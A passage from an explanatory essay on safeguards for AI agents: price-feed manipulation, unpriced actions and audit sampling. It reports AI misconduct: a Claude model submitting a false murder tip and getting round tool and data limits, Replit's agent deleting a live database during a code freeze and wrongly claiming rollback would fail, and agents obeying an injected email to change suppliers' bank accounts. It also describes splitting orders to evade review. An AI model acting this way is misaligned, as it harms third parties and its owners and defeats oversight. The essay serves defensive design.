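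Eisenberg returned about $67 million, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. He called the scheme a legal trading strategy. In April 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On May 23, 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud.

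The wire fraud ruling depended on whether Eisenberg had lied to anyone. Prosecutors argued that by pressing the "borrow" button he had implied that his collateral was valuable. The judge responded that the platform had measured the collateral's value automatically, and that no terms of service required him to repay. In a December 2025 appeal, prosecutors argued that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes repayment, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral.

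WilmerHale notes in *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) that the court didn't treat Mango's rules as an excuse for moving MNGO's price on other exchanges. But the court's reasoning about fraud has influenced at least one later case. In November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted two brothers who had made $25 million by exploiting automated trading bots on Ethereum. Toon reports in *Code is Law* (2026) that she found no material misrepresentation and compared the case with Eisenberg's.

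If a company's agent relies on a price that outsiders can move, the company can't count on fraud law to recover its losses, so it needs software that detects the bad price before the money goes out.

### Averaging the price over time

One common defence is to use the average price over a recent period, which forces a manipulator to hold the price up for longer. Suppose a token has traded at $10 and the software averages the last 30 one-minute prices. Somebody pushes the price to $50 for two minutes. The average rises to only

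(28 × $10 + 2 × $50) ÷ 30 = $12.67.

At 75%, the software would lend $9.50 per token, still less than the token's normal price. If it had used the current price, it would have lent $37.50.

Now suppose that bad news cuts the price from $10 to $5 and it stays there.

| Minutes after the fall | Current price | 30-minute average | Loan at 75% of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $9.83 | $7.37 |
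| 10 | $5 | $8.33 | $6.25 |
| 20 | $5 | $6.67 | $5.00 |
| 30 | $5 | $5.00 | $3.75 |

For almost 20 minutes, anyone can buy a token for $5, deposit it as collateral, borrow more than $5 against it and never repay the loan. Averaging the price over a shorter period would end this opportunity sooner, but the average would be easier to manipulate.

An approval limit fails in the opposite case, when the average lags behind a real rise. If the token jumps from $10 to $20, the average after ten minutes is $13.33. A $10,000 limit then lets the agent send 750 tokens, which are worth $15,000 at the current price. Most owners can tolerate that error, which is much smaller than the error a manipulated current price could cause.

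Averaging does little against a lasting mistake like Moonwell's, because a 30-minute average of the wrong price would have reached $1.12 after half an hour. If the software had averaged the exchange rate and then left out the multiplication, the result would have been wrong from the first minute.

### Comparing several sources

A second price source would have exposed Moonwell's error immediately, since cbETH was selling for about $2,200 elsewhere. However, both the sources and the calculations applied to them have to be independent. If the software had taken the cbETH rate from three providers and put each through the same faulty calculation, all three results would have been $1.12. Comparing exchanges also helps less when a token is thinly traded on all of them, because a manipulator may be able to move several prices at once.

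Price sources can also differ without manipulation, especially when markets move quickly. During a crash on October 10, 2025, Moonwell's price feeds differed from exchange prices, which Protos reports led to $12 million of liquidations and $1.7 million of bad debt. Software that stops whenever two sources differ by 5% would have caught the discrepancy, but it might also have stopped owners from selling during the crash.

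A gentler option than stopping is for the approval limit to value anything the agent sends at the higher of the two prices. With one source at $1.12 and another at $2,200, the $10,000 limit would again allow four tokens. A manipulator would have to push both prices down to get a larger transfer past the limit.

Using the higher of two prices leads to extra reviews. Suppose cbETH falls to $1,500 but one slow source still shows $2,200. A transfer of six tokens, worth $9,000, would appear to be worth $13,200 and go to a person. One unnecessary review does much less harm than a missed transfer of several million dollars. But an attacker who can raise either price could tire the reviewer with dozens of harmless requests.

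Some software reviews a trade only when the agent seems to lose money on it, based on comparing the value going out with the value coming in. This software should use the higher price for what the agent sends and the lower price for what it receives. If the agent pays $9,000 for tokens worth $500, and a manipulated feed prices them at $9,000, using the higher price for the tokens makes the trade look fair.

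### Discounts and limits without a price

Lenders can also protect themselves by discounting collateral that trades in a thin market. In the pool example, $10,000 was enough to quadruple the price. If the software lends only 25% of the quoted value, a manipulator who quadruples the price can borrow no more than the tokens were worth before. But honest holders of the token can borrow much less too. The discount has to grow if the market becomes thinner, so somebody must keep watching the market.

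Discounting the value of thinly traded tokens is counterproductive when an agent is sending them. A $12,000 transfer valued at $6,000 would fall below a $10,000 limit and go through without review.

Adding more price safeguards also gives developers more settings to get wrong. In March 2026, an error in the timing data of a price-limiting component at Aave, another lending platform, undervalued a token by about 2.85% and caused roughly $26 million of liquidations (Miller, 2026, *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*). The small error caused so many liquidations because many borrowers had borrowed almost as much as the rules allowed. The same error would hardly affect an approval limit, since a $10,000 limit would let through actions worth up to about $10,300.

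A limit on the number of tokens doesn't depend on prices. It is tedious to maintain, as the Lobstar case showed, but it works well as a backstop to a dollar limit. Suppose the agent needs approval for any transfer above $10,000 or above 10 cbETH. Normally, the dollar limit applies first, at four tokens. At Moonwell's wrong price, the quantity limit applies first, and the most the agent can transfer without approval is 10 tokens, worth $22,000. With only the dollar limit, it could transfer $19.6 million worth. The owner doesn't have to adjust the quantity limit for every price movement, because it only has to be roughly right.

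### When the price changes after approval

Even a correct price can be out of date by the time a transaction goes through. A person may take an hour to approve a request to sell 10 cbETH for about $22,000, and the price may fall in the meantime. On a blockchain, an attacker can also move the price, for instance by trading just ahead of the agent's order.

Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, proposes attaching conditions to the transaction itself. The software works in four steps:

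1. It simulates the transaction and records what would enter and leave the wallet.
2. It checks the result against the owner's rules at every price within 0.5% of the quoted one. In Ghosh's tests, a trade could lose at most 3% of its value plus $25, and all the trades in a session at most $5,000.
3. It calculates the smallest amounts the wallet may receive without breaking those rules, normally 1% below the simulated amounts.
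4. The wallet carries out the transaction only if the actual amounts meet these minimums. Otherwise it cancels everything.

For the cbETH sale, the wallet would have to receive at least $21,780. If the price had fallen by 3%, the sale would fail and the tokens would stay in the wallet. Many crypto exchanges already let a trader set such a minimum, but the agent usually chooses it, and a misled agent may choose zero.

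Ghosh tested the method on 260 simulated cases. In 50 of them, the attacker changed something between the check and the transaction. A version that only simulated the transaction in advance missed all 50 attacks, but with the full method the attacker gained nothing. Overall, the full method prevented 131 of 140 harmful transactions and allowed 117 of 120 harmless ones. Ghosh designed both the cases and the defence, so real attackers might do better.

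Showing a reviewer a simulation can make them more likely to approve an attack. In one kind of attack, the attacker replaces an exchange's code after the check. An AI reviewer approved this attack in two of five cases when it saw only the request, and in all five when it also saw a simulation, because the simulation had run before the replacement and showed no problem. Five cases are too few to measure the size of the effect, but a human reviewer could easily make the same mistake.

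The nine harmful transactions that got through came from an exchange that took about 1.8% of each trade. Each loss was within the 3% rule, so only the $5,000 session limit stopped the losses, after the attacker had taken up to $4,760.

The method also blocks some honest trades. For example, an agent might swap $100,000 of one token for $97,600 of another, a 2.4% loss that the rules allow. But if the outgoing token is really worth 0.5% more and the incoming one 0.5% less, the loss is $3,388, above the limit of $3,040 at those prices. The software therefore refuses the swap. In a test of 200 ordinary transactions, it allowed 183 when exchange prices stayed close to the feed and only 155 when they drifted away from it.

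Loosening the conditions would let more of these trades through, but an attacker could then take more from each one. Tight conditions are also risky in a falling market, because a sale that fails at $21,780 may have to happen later at $20,000. An owner who needs to sell urgently might reasonably accept a larger allowance, as long as the approval request shows the lowest amount the wallet could receive.

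These conditions don't correct a price that was already wrong. Ghosh's method blocks transfers of tokens with no price, but it assumes that the true price is within 0.5% of the feed. With Moonwell's feed, it would have checked prices between about $1.11 and $1.13. A swap of 1,000 cbETH, worth $2.2 million, for $1,120 in cash would have satisfied every rule.

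## A false police tip, a deleted database and a changed bank account

Price feeds only cover things that people buy and sell. An agent spends nothing when it submits a form, deletes a file or edits a contact record, so these actions don't count toward a spending limit. The price can be missing for three reasons: the harm falls on people outside the transaction, nobody sells the thing that was lost, or the action does no damage itself but lets somebody do damage later.

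### The false murder tip

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved killing to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information from the public. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described a real homicide and had a tip form.

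The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions. A ban on purchases is a spending limit of zero, and the model obeyed it. The instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, and "destructive" was too vague to stop a false witness statement.

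Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other sensitive forms that Claude shouldn't have submitted. It also describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around data restrictions, and used URL shorteners to avoid a web-fetching tool's limits. Bot Mutiny reports that in one of the data cases, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the fee. A company that monitored only the agent's spending would have had no reason to object, because the agent had saved it money.

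Free actions may also lack the safeguards that purchases have. Online shops usually show the total on a final page before taking payment, but many free forms have no such page. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Claude several times submitted the form by mistake because it expected another confirmation page, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

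### Eighty-one days without anyone noticing

Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The company had started reviewing old test records in July, beginning with its cybersecurity tests, and Novaknown reports that it left "lower-risk" tests such as this one until last. That order was reasonable, since the cybersecurity tests had led to break-ins at three real organisations. But with that order, a wrong guess about the stakes delayed the discovery as well as allowing the model to send the tip.

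Anthropic shut down the test when it found the tip and told the police another nine days later, on October 7. The department called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it had finished its technical review.

The tip did little damage. The notification email went into a spam folder, and the department never forwarded the tip to the centre that vets leads for detectives. Anthropic says all the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Novaknown objects that the police department's spam filter and review rules limited the harm in Philadelphia, and that nothing at Anthropic caught the tip. This is a fair criticism of the original test, but Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built software that blocked all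 the reported cases in a rerun.

The small loss in this case is also a poor guide to the stakes. In the cost rule for reviews, L should be the average loss across all the outcomes a false tip could have, including those where a detective reads it.

### Who bore the risk

If a detective had believed the tip, the police would have spent hours on a false lead, the victim's family might have heard about a new witness who didn't exist, and somebody who happened to live on the street might have faced questions about a murder. None of them had agreed to take part in Anthropic's test, and their losses wouldn't have appeared in the company's accounts. Economists call such a loss an externality.

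Externalities distort the cost rule because the company that runs the agent both chooses L and pays for the reviews. If it counts only its own losses, a false tip causes it some embarrassment at most, and only if somebody finds out. Harm to outsiders has also occurred in another test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a security test by the UK AI Security Institute.

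Lowering the money limit can't fix this, since it was already zero. The company needs a trigger based on the action, such as a rule that a person must approve any form sent to an outside organisation. That rule would also require approval for newsletter sign-ups, so the company would probably want exceptions for harmless forms, and somebody would have to decide which ones qualify.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

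In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the application's live database. Lemkin wrote on X that the database had held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

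The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it worked. The lasting loss was mostly his time, though it could have been much worse if he had believed the agent. Most of the details come from his own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

Lemkin reported $607.70 in usage charges for the agent over three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly plan. A spending limit could have capped those charges, but it would have prevented the deletion only if the agent had happened to reach the limit first. Deleting a database involves no payment, and the command costs about the same whether the database holds two records or two million.

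Lemkin's database wasn't for sale, so it had no market price, but its value could be estimated from the cost of rebuilding it. If each of the 2,402 records took 20 minutes to research at $30 an hour, rebuilding it would cost about $24,000. But if Lemkin could restore a copy made an hour earlier, he would lose only an hour's changes, worth perhaps $100.

| State of the backup | L | p × L × d, if p = 1% and d = 0.8 | Worth a $5 review? |
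|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | $24,000 | $192 | Yes |
| Working copy from an hour ago | $100 | $0.80 | No |

The stakes therefore depend on whether somebody can undo the deletion, which is why some proposed scales score reversibility directly. A good backup can make a review unnecessary, but the company has to test the backup rather than rely on what the agent says about it. Replit's agent wrongly said that a rollback would not work, and it would be more dangerous for an agent to say that a rollback would work when it would not.

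Replacement cost also fails for records that nobody can collect again. A shop can research its suppliers again, but it can't reconstruct last month's customer messages if it loses the only copy.

After the incident, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan changes without making them. If an agent can't reach the live database while writing code, nobody has to estimate what the database is worth or approve each command.

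### A supplier's new bank account

The change of bank details in the earlier cost table had a price of $0 and put $80,000 at stake. Criminals have used this kind of change for years, usually by writing to a company in the name of a supplier and asking it to pay future invoices into a different account. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 complaints of business email fraud in 2024, with reported losses of about $2.77 billion, or roughly $129,000 each. (The total includes related schemes, such as fake requests from a manager.)

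In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) tested whether AI agents would make such a change. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs can access. Researchers have proved mathematically that certain versions of it enforce their access rules. Alhindi built a team of five agents on seL4 to handle invoices for a small firm. One read email, one checked invoices, one approved payments, one made them and one coordinated the others. Each could use only the tools its job required, so the agent that read email couldn't make payments.

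The test mailbox held two honest invoices and one malicious email. The malicious email came from a supplier's usual address and contained a genuine invoice and an instruction for any AI assistant to replace the supplier's bank account. Alhindi ran the team 40 times. The instruction reached the coordinator in 23 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in 7 of them. In one of those 7, it also replaced the accounts of the two honest suppliers.

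At the end of the test, the firm had lost no money in any of the 40 runs, because the agents had approved each invoice with the old account before the change. But in 7 runs, the next payment to at least one supplier would have gone to the wrong account.

Alhindi then replaced the agent that read email with an ordinary program, which extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no account changed, because the text that had misled the coordinator never reached an agent. The approach suits invoices, where the firm needs only a few fields, but it wouldn't help an agent that has to read and summarise customers' letters. The 7-in-40 rate is specific to one email, one team and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models may be harder to mislead.

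Reviewing only the later payments that exceed a money limit gives weak protection. Suppose the supplier sends an invoice for $4,000 every month, the firm reviews payments above $5,000, and the supplier complains after three payments fail to arrive. The firm has lost $12,000 without reviewing any of them. If it lowers the limit to $1,000, a manager will review every payment, but each request will show a familiar supplier, a genuine invoice and the expected amount. Only the account number will be wrong, and few managers know their suppliers' account numbers from memory.

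The fraud is much easier to catch when the account changes. Someone can phone the supplier on a number the firm had on file before the email arrived. At $60 an hour, a ten-minute call costs $10 and protects all three payments.

### Permissions and spending authorisations

Many other actions move no money but determine who can move it later. An agent might invite a new administrator, create a password for another program or, as in AdCP, raise its own campaign's budget.

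Approving access to crypto tokens is particularly dangerous. On Ethereum, a token's owner can sign an approval that lets another program take tokens from the wallet later. Many applications ask for an unlimited approval so that the user has to sign only once. In December 2021, attackers altered the website of BadgerDAO, a platform where people deposited crypto to earn a return, so that it asked visitors to sign approvals letting the attackers take their tokens. The attackers then took about $120 million. A limit on outgoing transfers would not have caught the approvals, because signing one transfers $0.

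These are the easiest actions to value among those with no price, because software can often look up how much money they make available and compare that amount with the limit.

| Action | Money moved | Amount to compare with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a budget from $50,000 to $500,000 | $0 | $450,000 |
| Change the supplier's bank details | $0 | $12,000, the payments due before the supplier complains |
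| Sign an unlimited token approval | $0 | The wallet's whole balance of that token |
| Add an administrator | $0 | Everything the administrator could authorise |

The amounts are maximums, and most budget increases don't end with anybody losing the whole budget. But this will cause few extra reviews if agents grant permissions far less often than they make payments. The estimates can also be too low. An unlimited approval covers tokens that arrive next year, and the possible loss from adding an administrator who can change the limits has no maximum. A company should simply require approval for adding an administrator, as Stripe's rules allow.

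A company can also give the agent fewer permissions from the start. Alhindi ran agents on part of AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent reads. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agents could use every function, and 7% of the time when they could use only the functions that each task required. With no attack present, the restriction lowered the share of tasks completed from 68% to 58%, although this difference could be due to chance. Real companies would probably see a smaller improvement in security, because Alhindi took the permissions from each task's model solution, and a company rarely knows in advance exactly what an agent will need.

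About half of the attacks that still succeeded used a payment function that the agent needed to pay a bill, so the agent had permission to send money and sent it to the attacker. A money limit is useful here because it caps each loss. Restricting permissions had already stopped most of the attacks that a money limit would miss.

### How regulators put a price on a life

A supporter of money limits could answer that a company can assign its own price where no market price exists. Governments already do this for deaths. When US regulators decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, they use the value of a statistical life, which is derived from what people will pay or accept for small changes in their risk of dying.

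Much of the evidence comes from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers each year and pays $1,370 more. Ten thousand workers in the riskier job receive $13.7 million more between them, and on average one of them dies because of the extra risk. So

value of a statistical life = extra pay ÷ extra risk = $1,370 ÷ 0.0001 = $13.7 million.

Economists have to separate the effect of risk on pay from the effects of education, experience and industry. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at $13.7 million for 2024. It starts from the average of nine wage studies, $9.1 million for 2012, and adjusts it for inflation and growth in real incomes. By this measure, a road barrier that prevents one death is worth building for $10 million but not for $20 million. The department values injuries as fractions of the same figure, from 0.3%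 for a minor injury (about $41,000) to 59.3% for a critical one (about $8.1 million).

The method also applies to agents. Suppose an agent manages a hospital's appointments, and wrongly cancelling one raises the patient's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Each wrong cancellation counts as a $137 loss. If 5% of the agent's cancellations are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of errors, reviewing a cancellation prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × $137 × 0.8 = $5.48. A review that costs $5 is therefore barely worth doing, even though the cancellation itself has no price.

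If software uses only a money limit to decide which actions humans review, refusing to price an action has the same effect as pricing it at zero, which is lower than almost anybody would choose.

The price often doesn't have to be accurate, either. If an agent's forms to outside organisations contain a serious error one time in ten, a $5 review that catches 80% of errors is worth doing whenever the loss exceeds

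$5 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8) = $62.50.

A false murder tip that reached detectives could easily cost more than that in working time, so reviewing a tip that is likely to be read is justified even before anyone puts a figure on the family's distress. White House guidance on regulation recommends the same approach, called break-even analysis, when an agency can't price a benefit.

### Rare harms and disputed prices

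Break-even analysis is less helpful when an error usually does no harm but occasionally causes a disaster. Suppose an agent sometimes copies a customer's home address into a document that outsiders can read. Almost always, nobody looks, but very rarely somebody uses the address to find and attack the customer. The company prices that outcome at $1 million, and 10% of the agent's copies are mistakes.

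| Chance that a mistake leads to an attack | Average loss per mistake | Loss prevented by a review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $8.00 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 | $0.08 |

The review is worth $5 in the first row but not in the second, and the company has no way to tell which row is right. That is a bigger problem for the company than putting a price on an attack. Wage studies can draw on data from millions of workers and thousands of workplace deaths a year, but there are hardly any records of agents' rare mistakes. According to Novaknown, Al Jazeera described the Philadelphia tip as the first known case of an AI sending a false tip to the authorities. One tip in a spam folder is not enough to estimate how often false tips lead to wrongful arrests.

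People also disagree about what price to put on a life. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency abandoned an analysis that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults, after older people protested. Agencies now generally use one figure for everyone, even though richer people will pay more for safety. The wage data couldn't have settled that choice, because it was a moral one.

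A company that prices the harm its own agents could cause also has a conflict of interest, because it pays for the reviews and saves money by setting low prices for harm to others. The victim's family in Philadelphia had no say in the price of a false tip. Still, critics can challenge a specific figure if it is published. An outside body could also set the figures, as the Department of Transportation does for road projects.

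### Harms to people's rights

The wage method is based on a bargain in which a worker takes a riskier job in return for extra pay. A person whom the police question because of a false tip has made no such bargain and receives no payment.

The law often responds to such harms with prohibitions. In Pennsylvania, it is an offence to pretend to have information about a crime when reporting to the police, even if the tip takes up only a few minutes of their time. Legislators also set compensation for some violations of rights, and US federal law allows up to $50,000 for each year of wrongful imprisonment. But paying that compensation in advance would not entitle a prosecutor to imprison an innocent person.

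The cost rule uses prices only to decide whether a person reviews an action. A reviewer who sees a discriminatory housing advertisement should reject it because it is illegal, however profitable it would be. Putting a monetary value on the harm to trigger that review doesn't mean the landlord may pay to discriminate.

Even so, if a company puts any finite price on violations, some will go unreviewed. Suppose it values an illegal exclusion from a housing advertisement at $5,000, expects one in 1,000 advertisements to contain one, and assumes that review would catch 80% of them. Each review then prevents an average loss of 0.001 × $5,000 × 0.8 = $4, so the company skips it if it costs $5. Over 10,000 advertisements, about ten would illegally exclude people, and no reviewer would see any of them. AdCP avoids this calculation by requiring human review of every housing campaign, whatever its budget.

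## How auditors combine size, judgement and chance

A company that can't review every housing advertisement can still check some at random. Financial auditors have long done this. They give an independent opinion on a company's accounts, but have time to check only a small share of what may be millions of transactions. They concentrate on large amounts, as a company using a money threshold would, but they also use judgement to identify small errors that matter and check some small transactions at random.

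### When a small error is material

An error in a company's accounts is material if it would probably affect the decision of a reasonable investor. According to Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality*, John White, a former director of the SEC division that oversees company disclosures, stressed that the legal test is what "would" matter to investors rather than what "could". The stricter test spares companies from having to publish large amounts of trivial information.

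Accountants often use a rule of thumb that an error below 5% is immaterial. The result depends on whether they take 5% of profit, sales, total assets or a single line in the accounts. Suppose a company with $100 million of sales lost $200,000, but an error of $300,000 makes its accounts show a $100,000 profit. The error is 0.3% of sales, yet an investor would want to know about it.

Companies also learned to exploit the rule. SEC chairman Arthur Levitt complained that some "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" and then excuse them as too small to matter, as quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*. The SEC's staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which describes a company whose errors together overstate its profit by 4%, or two cents a share. The managers and the auditor accept the accounts because no item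 is wrong by more than 5%.

The staff rejected that reasoning. They allowed the 5% rule as a first step, but wrote that relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law." A percentage doesn't show what an error changes, which is what investors care about. In the staff's example, the company earned 50 cents a share but reported 52. If analysts had forecast 52 cents, the error would hide that the company missed the forecast.

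The staff listed circumstances that can make a small error material, including when it:

- turns a loss into a profit, or a profit into a loss;
- hides a change in earnings or another trend;
- hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts;
- affects whether the company is complying with regulations or a loan agreement;
- increases managers' pay, for example by earning them a bonus;
- conceals an unlawful transaction.

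In several of these cases, a small amount matters because it crosses a threshold that something larger depends on. An agent's payments can do the same. If a loan agreement requires a company to keep $100,000 in the bank and it has $100,020, a $30 payment could put it in default. Software can check for this if somebody has entered the threshold.

The staff also treated intent as evidence. Managers who deliberately adjust the accounts by a small amount presumably expect investors to care about the difference. A similar inference could help with agents. If a log shows that an agent cancelled a $900 order when it learned the order needed approval, then placed two $450 orders, a person should review both new orders.

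Auditors must consider each error separately and then all of them together. If a company overstates its sales and its expenses by the same large amount, its profit is right but its accounts are still misleading. Small errors that recur every year can also add up to a material one.

The bulletin appears to remain in force, although it sets out the staff's interpretation and isn't a Commission rule. Thomson Reuters reported that experts at an SEC advisory committee meeting in March 2024 saw no need to change the guidance but thought people might need better training in applying it.

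Auditors can also use judgement to excuse an error above a limit. In December 2026 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates US auditors, issued guidance on errors too trivial for auditors to add to their list of errors found. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB issues guidance on auditors’ treatment of misstatements*, reports that an error above a fixed cut-off may still be "clearly trivial" because of its size, nature and circumstances. An agent's reviewer faces a comparable case with the $900 laptop that a shop will take back.

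This kind of judgement takes time and information. US accounting standard-setters declined to set a general formula for materiality because the predominant view was that only people with all the facts could judge it. An auditor may spend days on a difficult item, while a manager approving an agent's request may have a minute and one screen of details. A company would therefore need to turn most of its qualitative factors into conditions that software can test in advance.

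### Selecting dollars instead of transactions

Judgement helps with errors an auditor has found, but the auditor must first choose which transactions to examine. Checking only the largest would leave the small ones unexamined. The AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021), the Australian version of the international standard, requires auditors who use sampling to give every item a chance of selection.

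Monetary-unit sampling does this while still favouring large items. The auditor selects individual dollars at regular intervals and examines whichever transactions contain them. Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells developed an early version with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University and presented it in 1963, according to the US National Research Council report *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*. US government auditors still use the method, and GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026) includes revised examples of how to document it.

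Suppose an auditor wants to make 50 selections from payments that total $1,000,000.

1. The auditor divides the total by the number of selections, which gives an interval of $20,000.
2. A computer picks a random starting point between 1 and 20,000, such as 13,500.
3. The auditor lists the payments and numbers their dollars consecutively.
4. The auditor examines the payment that contains dollar 13,500, then the ones that contain dollars 33,500, 53,500 and so on, up to 993,500.

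The list might begin like this.

| Payment | Amount | Dollars it contains | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | 1–9,000 | No |
| B | $6,000 | 9,001–15,000 | Yes, contains 13,500 |
| C | $200 | 15,001–15,200 | No |
| D | $0 | None | No |
| E | $25,000 | 15,201–40,200 | Yes, contains 33,500 |
| F | $12,000 | 40,201–52,200 | No |
| G | $3,000 | 52,201–55,200 | Yes, contains 53,500 |

For any payment up to $20,000,

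chance of selection = amount ÷ $20,000.

The auditor therefore always examines a $20,000 payment, has a 1% chance of examining a $200 payment, and never examines a $0 one. The sample also always includes any payment larger than the interval.

This emphasis on large items has some support in data. In audits of money that customers owed, 2.4% of items were wrong in the typical (median) data set, and for stocks of goods the figure was 15.4%. In both, larger items were more likely to be wrong. But the average size of an error didn't appear to depend on the item's recorded amount. The amount was some guide to where the errors were, and a poor guide to how much a typical error would cost. (An accounting firm had supplied data sets with many errors, so the rates may be higher than usual.)

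### What the sample shows about the rest

Each selected dollar represents $20,000 of payments. If the auditor finds that a $5,000 payment should have been $4,000, it is overstated by 20%. The auditor applies that 20% to the $20,000, which gives an estimated error of $4,000, then adds up these estimates to get the likely error in the full $1,000,000.

Even a perfect sample leaves some doubt. Let p be the share of all dollars that are wrong. If the auditor selects n dollars at random, the chance of finding no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5%, with n = 50, gives

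p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%.

The auditor can then be 95% confident that the payments contain less than about $58,000 of overstatement, provided no payment is overstated by more than its full amount. With 200 clean selections, the figure would fall to about $15,000. The remaining doubt is sampling risk, which grows as the sample shrinks, according to PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling.

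The margin of error used in opinion polls can be badly wrong in auditing, because most samples contain few errors or none. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports simulations in which 1% of items were wrong and the auditor sampled 100 items. The true error was above the top of the 95% range in 48.5% of cases, when it should have been in about 2.5%. A company that samples an agent's work could make the same mistake and conclude from a few dozen correct orders that the agent almost never errs.

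### Splitting no longer hides a payment

If somebody splits a $20,000 payment into a hundred payments of $200, each has a 1% chance of selection, so the expected number of selections is still 100 × 0.01 = 1. A $500 approval limit would have caught the original payment but none of the smaller ones.

The expected number of selections is still one, but the actual number can vary. If the hundred payments are next to each other on the list, they cover 20,000 consecutive dollars and the auditor will select exactly one. If the software instead decides on each payment separately, it may select several or none.

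| How the $20,000 is paid | Chance for each payment | Expected selections | Chance of no selection | Reviews under a $500 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One payment | 100% | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Four payments of $5,000 | 25% | 1 | 32% | 4 |
| A hundred payments of $200 | 1% | 1 | 37% | 0 |

Sorting the list by supplier before selecting would put most split payments side by side. Any $20,000 paid to one supplier would then contain a selected dollar, however many payments it was split into.

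A $200 order for printer paper looks harmless, and the reviewer will probably approve it unless the screen also shows the other 99 orders. Unlike a running total, random selection can pick out one of these orders even if the company doesn't know they are related, and the reviewer can then look for the rest.

Selecting by amount also means that an agent in training gains nothing by splitting orders, though it can still gain by trimming them. A $900 order has a 4.5% chance of review, while two $450 orders have a 2.25% chance each, so the average deduction from the agent's score is the same.

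### Understated and missing items

Monetary-unit sampling works badly when the recorded amount is too low. A $20,000 payment recorded as $200 has a 1% chance of selection instead of 100%. The Lobstar transfer would have had a 1.5% chance if the software had used the agent's own figure of $300. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a manual for audit software, recommends the method for data with few errors, most of them overstatements, and no items recorded at zero.

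Those conditions often fail. According to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, errors in what a company owes its suppliers tend to be understatements. An unpaid bill missing from the accounts is the extreme case, because it adds no dollars to the list.

AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition* explains that auditors usually leave zero and negative balances out of the sample and use targeted tests for them, especially where refunds, write-offs or missing transactions may be involved. To look for missing bills, an auditor can start from a different list, such as payments made after the end of the year, and check whether each one belonged in the earlier accounts.

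A company can test an agent's records in the same way. As well as sampling the agent's log, it can start from the bank statement and look for payments missing from the log. Actions with no price need their own sample. For example, the company could review 1% of the agent's edits to customer records, whatever their apparent value.

Sampling all free actions at the same rate would be a mistake, though. If an agent changes suppliers' bank details five times a month, a 1% sample would include such a change about once every 20 months. Auditors divide items into groups when some carry more risk, and they can check everything in a group if they expect many errors. A company could likewise review every change of bank details and a small share of routine edits. AUASB warns that results from one group can't be reliably applied to another, so a clean sample of routine edits would be no reason to trust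 the changes to bank details.

### Random review of an agent's small actions

Auditors normally know the total before they choose a sample, but an agent keeps making payments, so its total isn't known in advance. Software outside the agent can instead draw a random number for each payment and select that payment for review with a probability equal to its amount divided by the sampling interval. The agent shouldn't be able to predict the draw or choose which of its own actions a person checks. For small, similar orders, the company could review a fixed share.

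Consider the imaginary purchasing agent that overpaid on forty orders after reading a misleading web page. Suppose the company had reviewed a random tenth of its orders on the day it placed them, and that reviewers recognised overpriced orders 80% of the time. Each order would have had an 8% chance of exposing the problem. The chance of catching at least one of the forty is

1 − 0.92⁴⁰ = 96%.

The company would have had a more than 50% chance of discovering the problem by the ninth order. By then it would have overpaid by at most about 75,000 rupees, compared with 333,000 for all forty.

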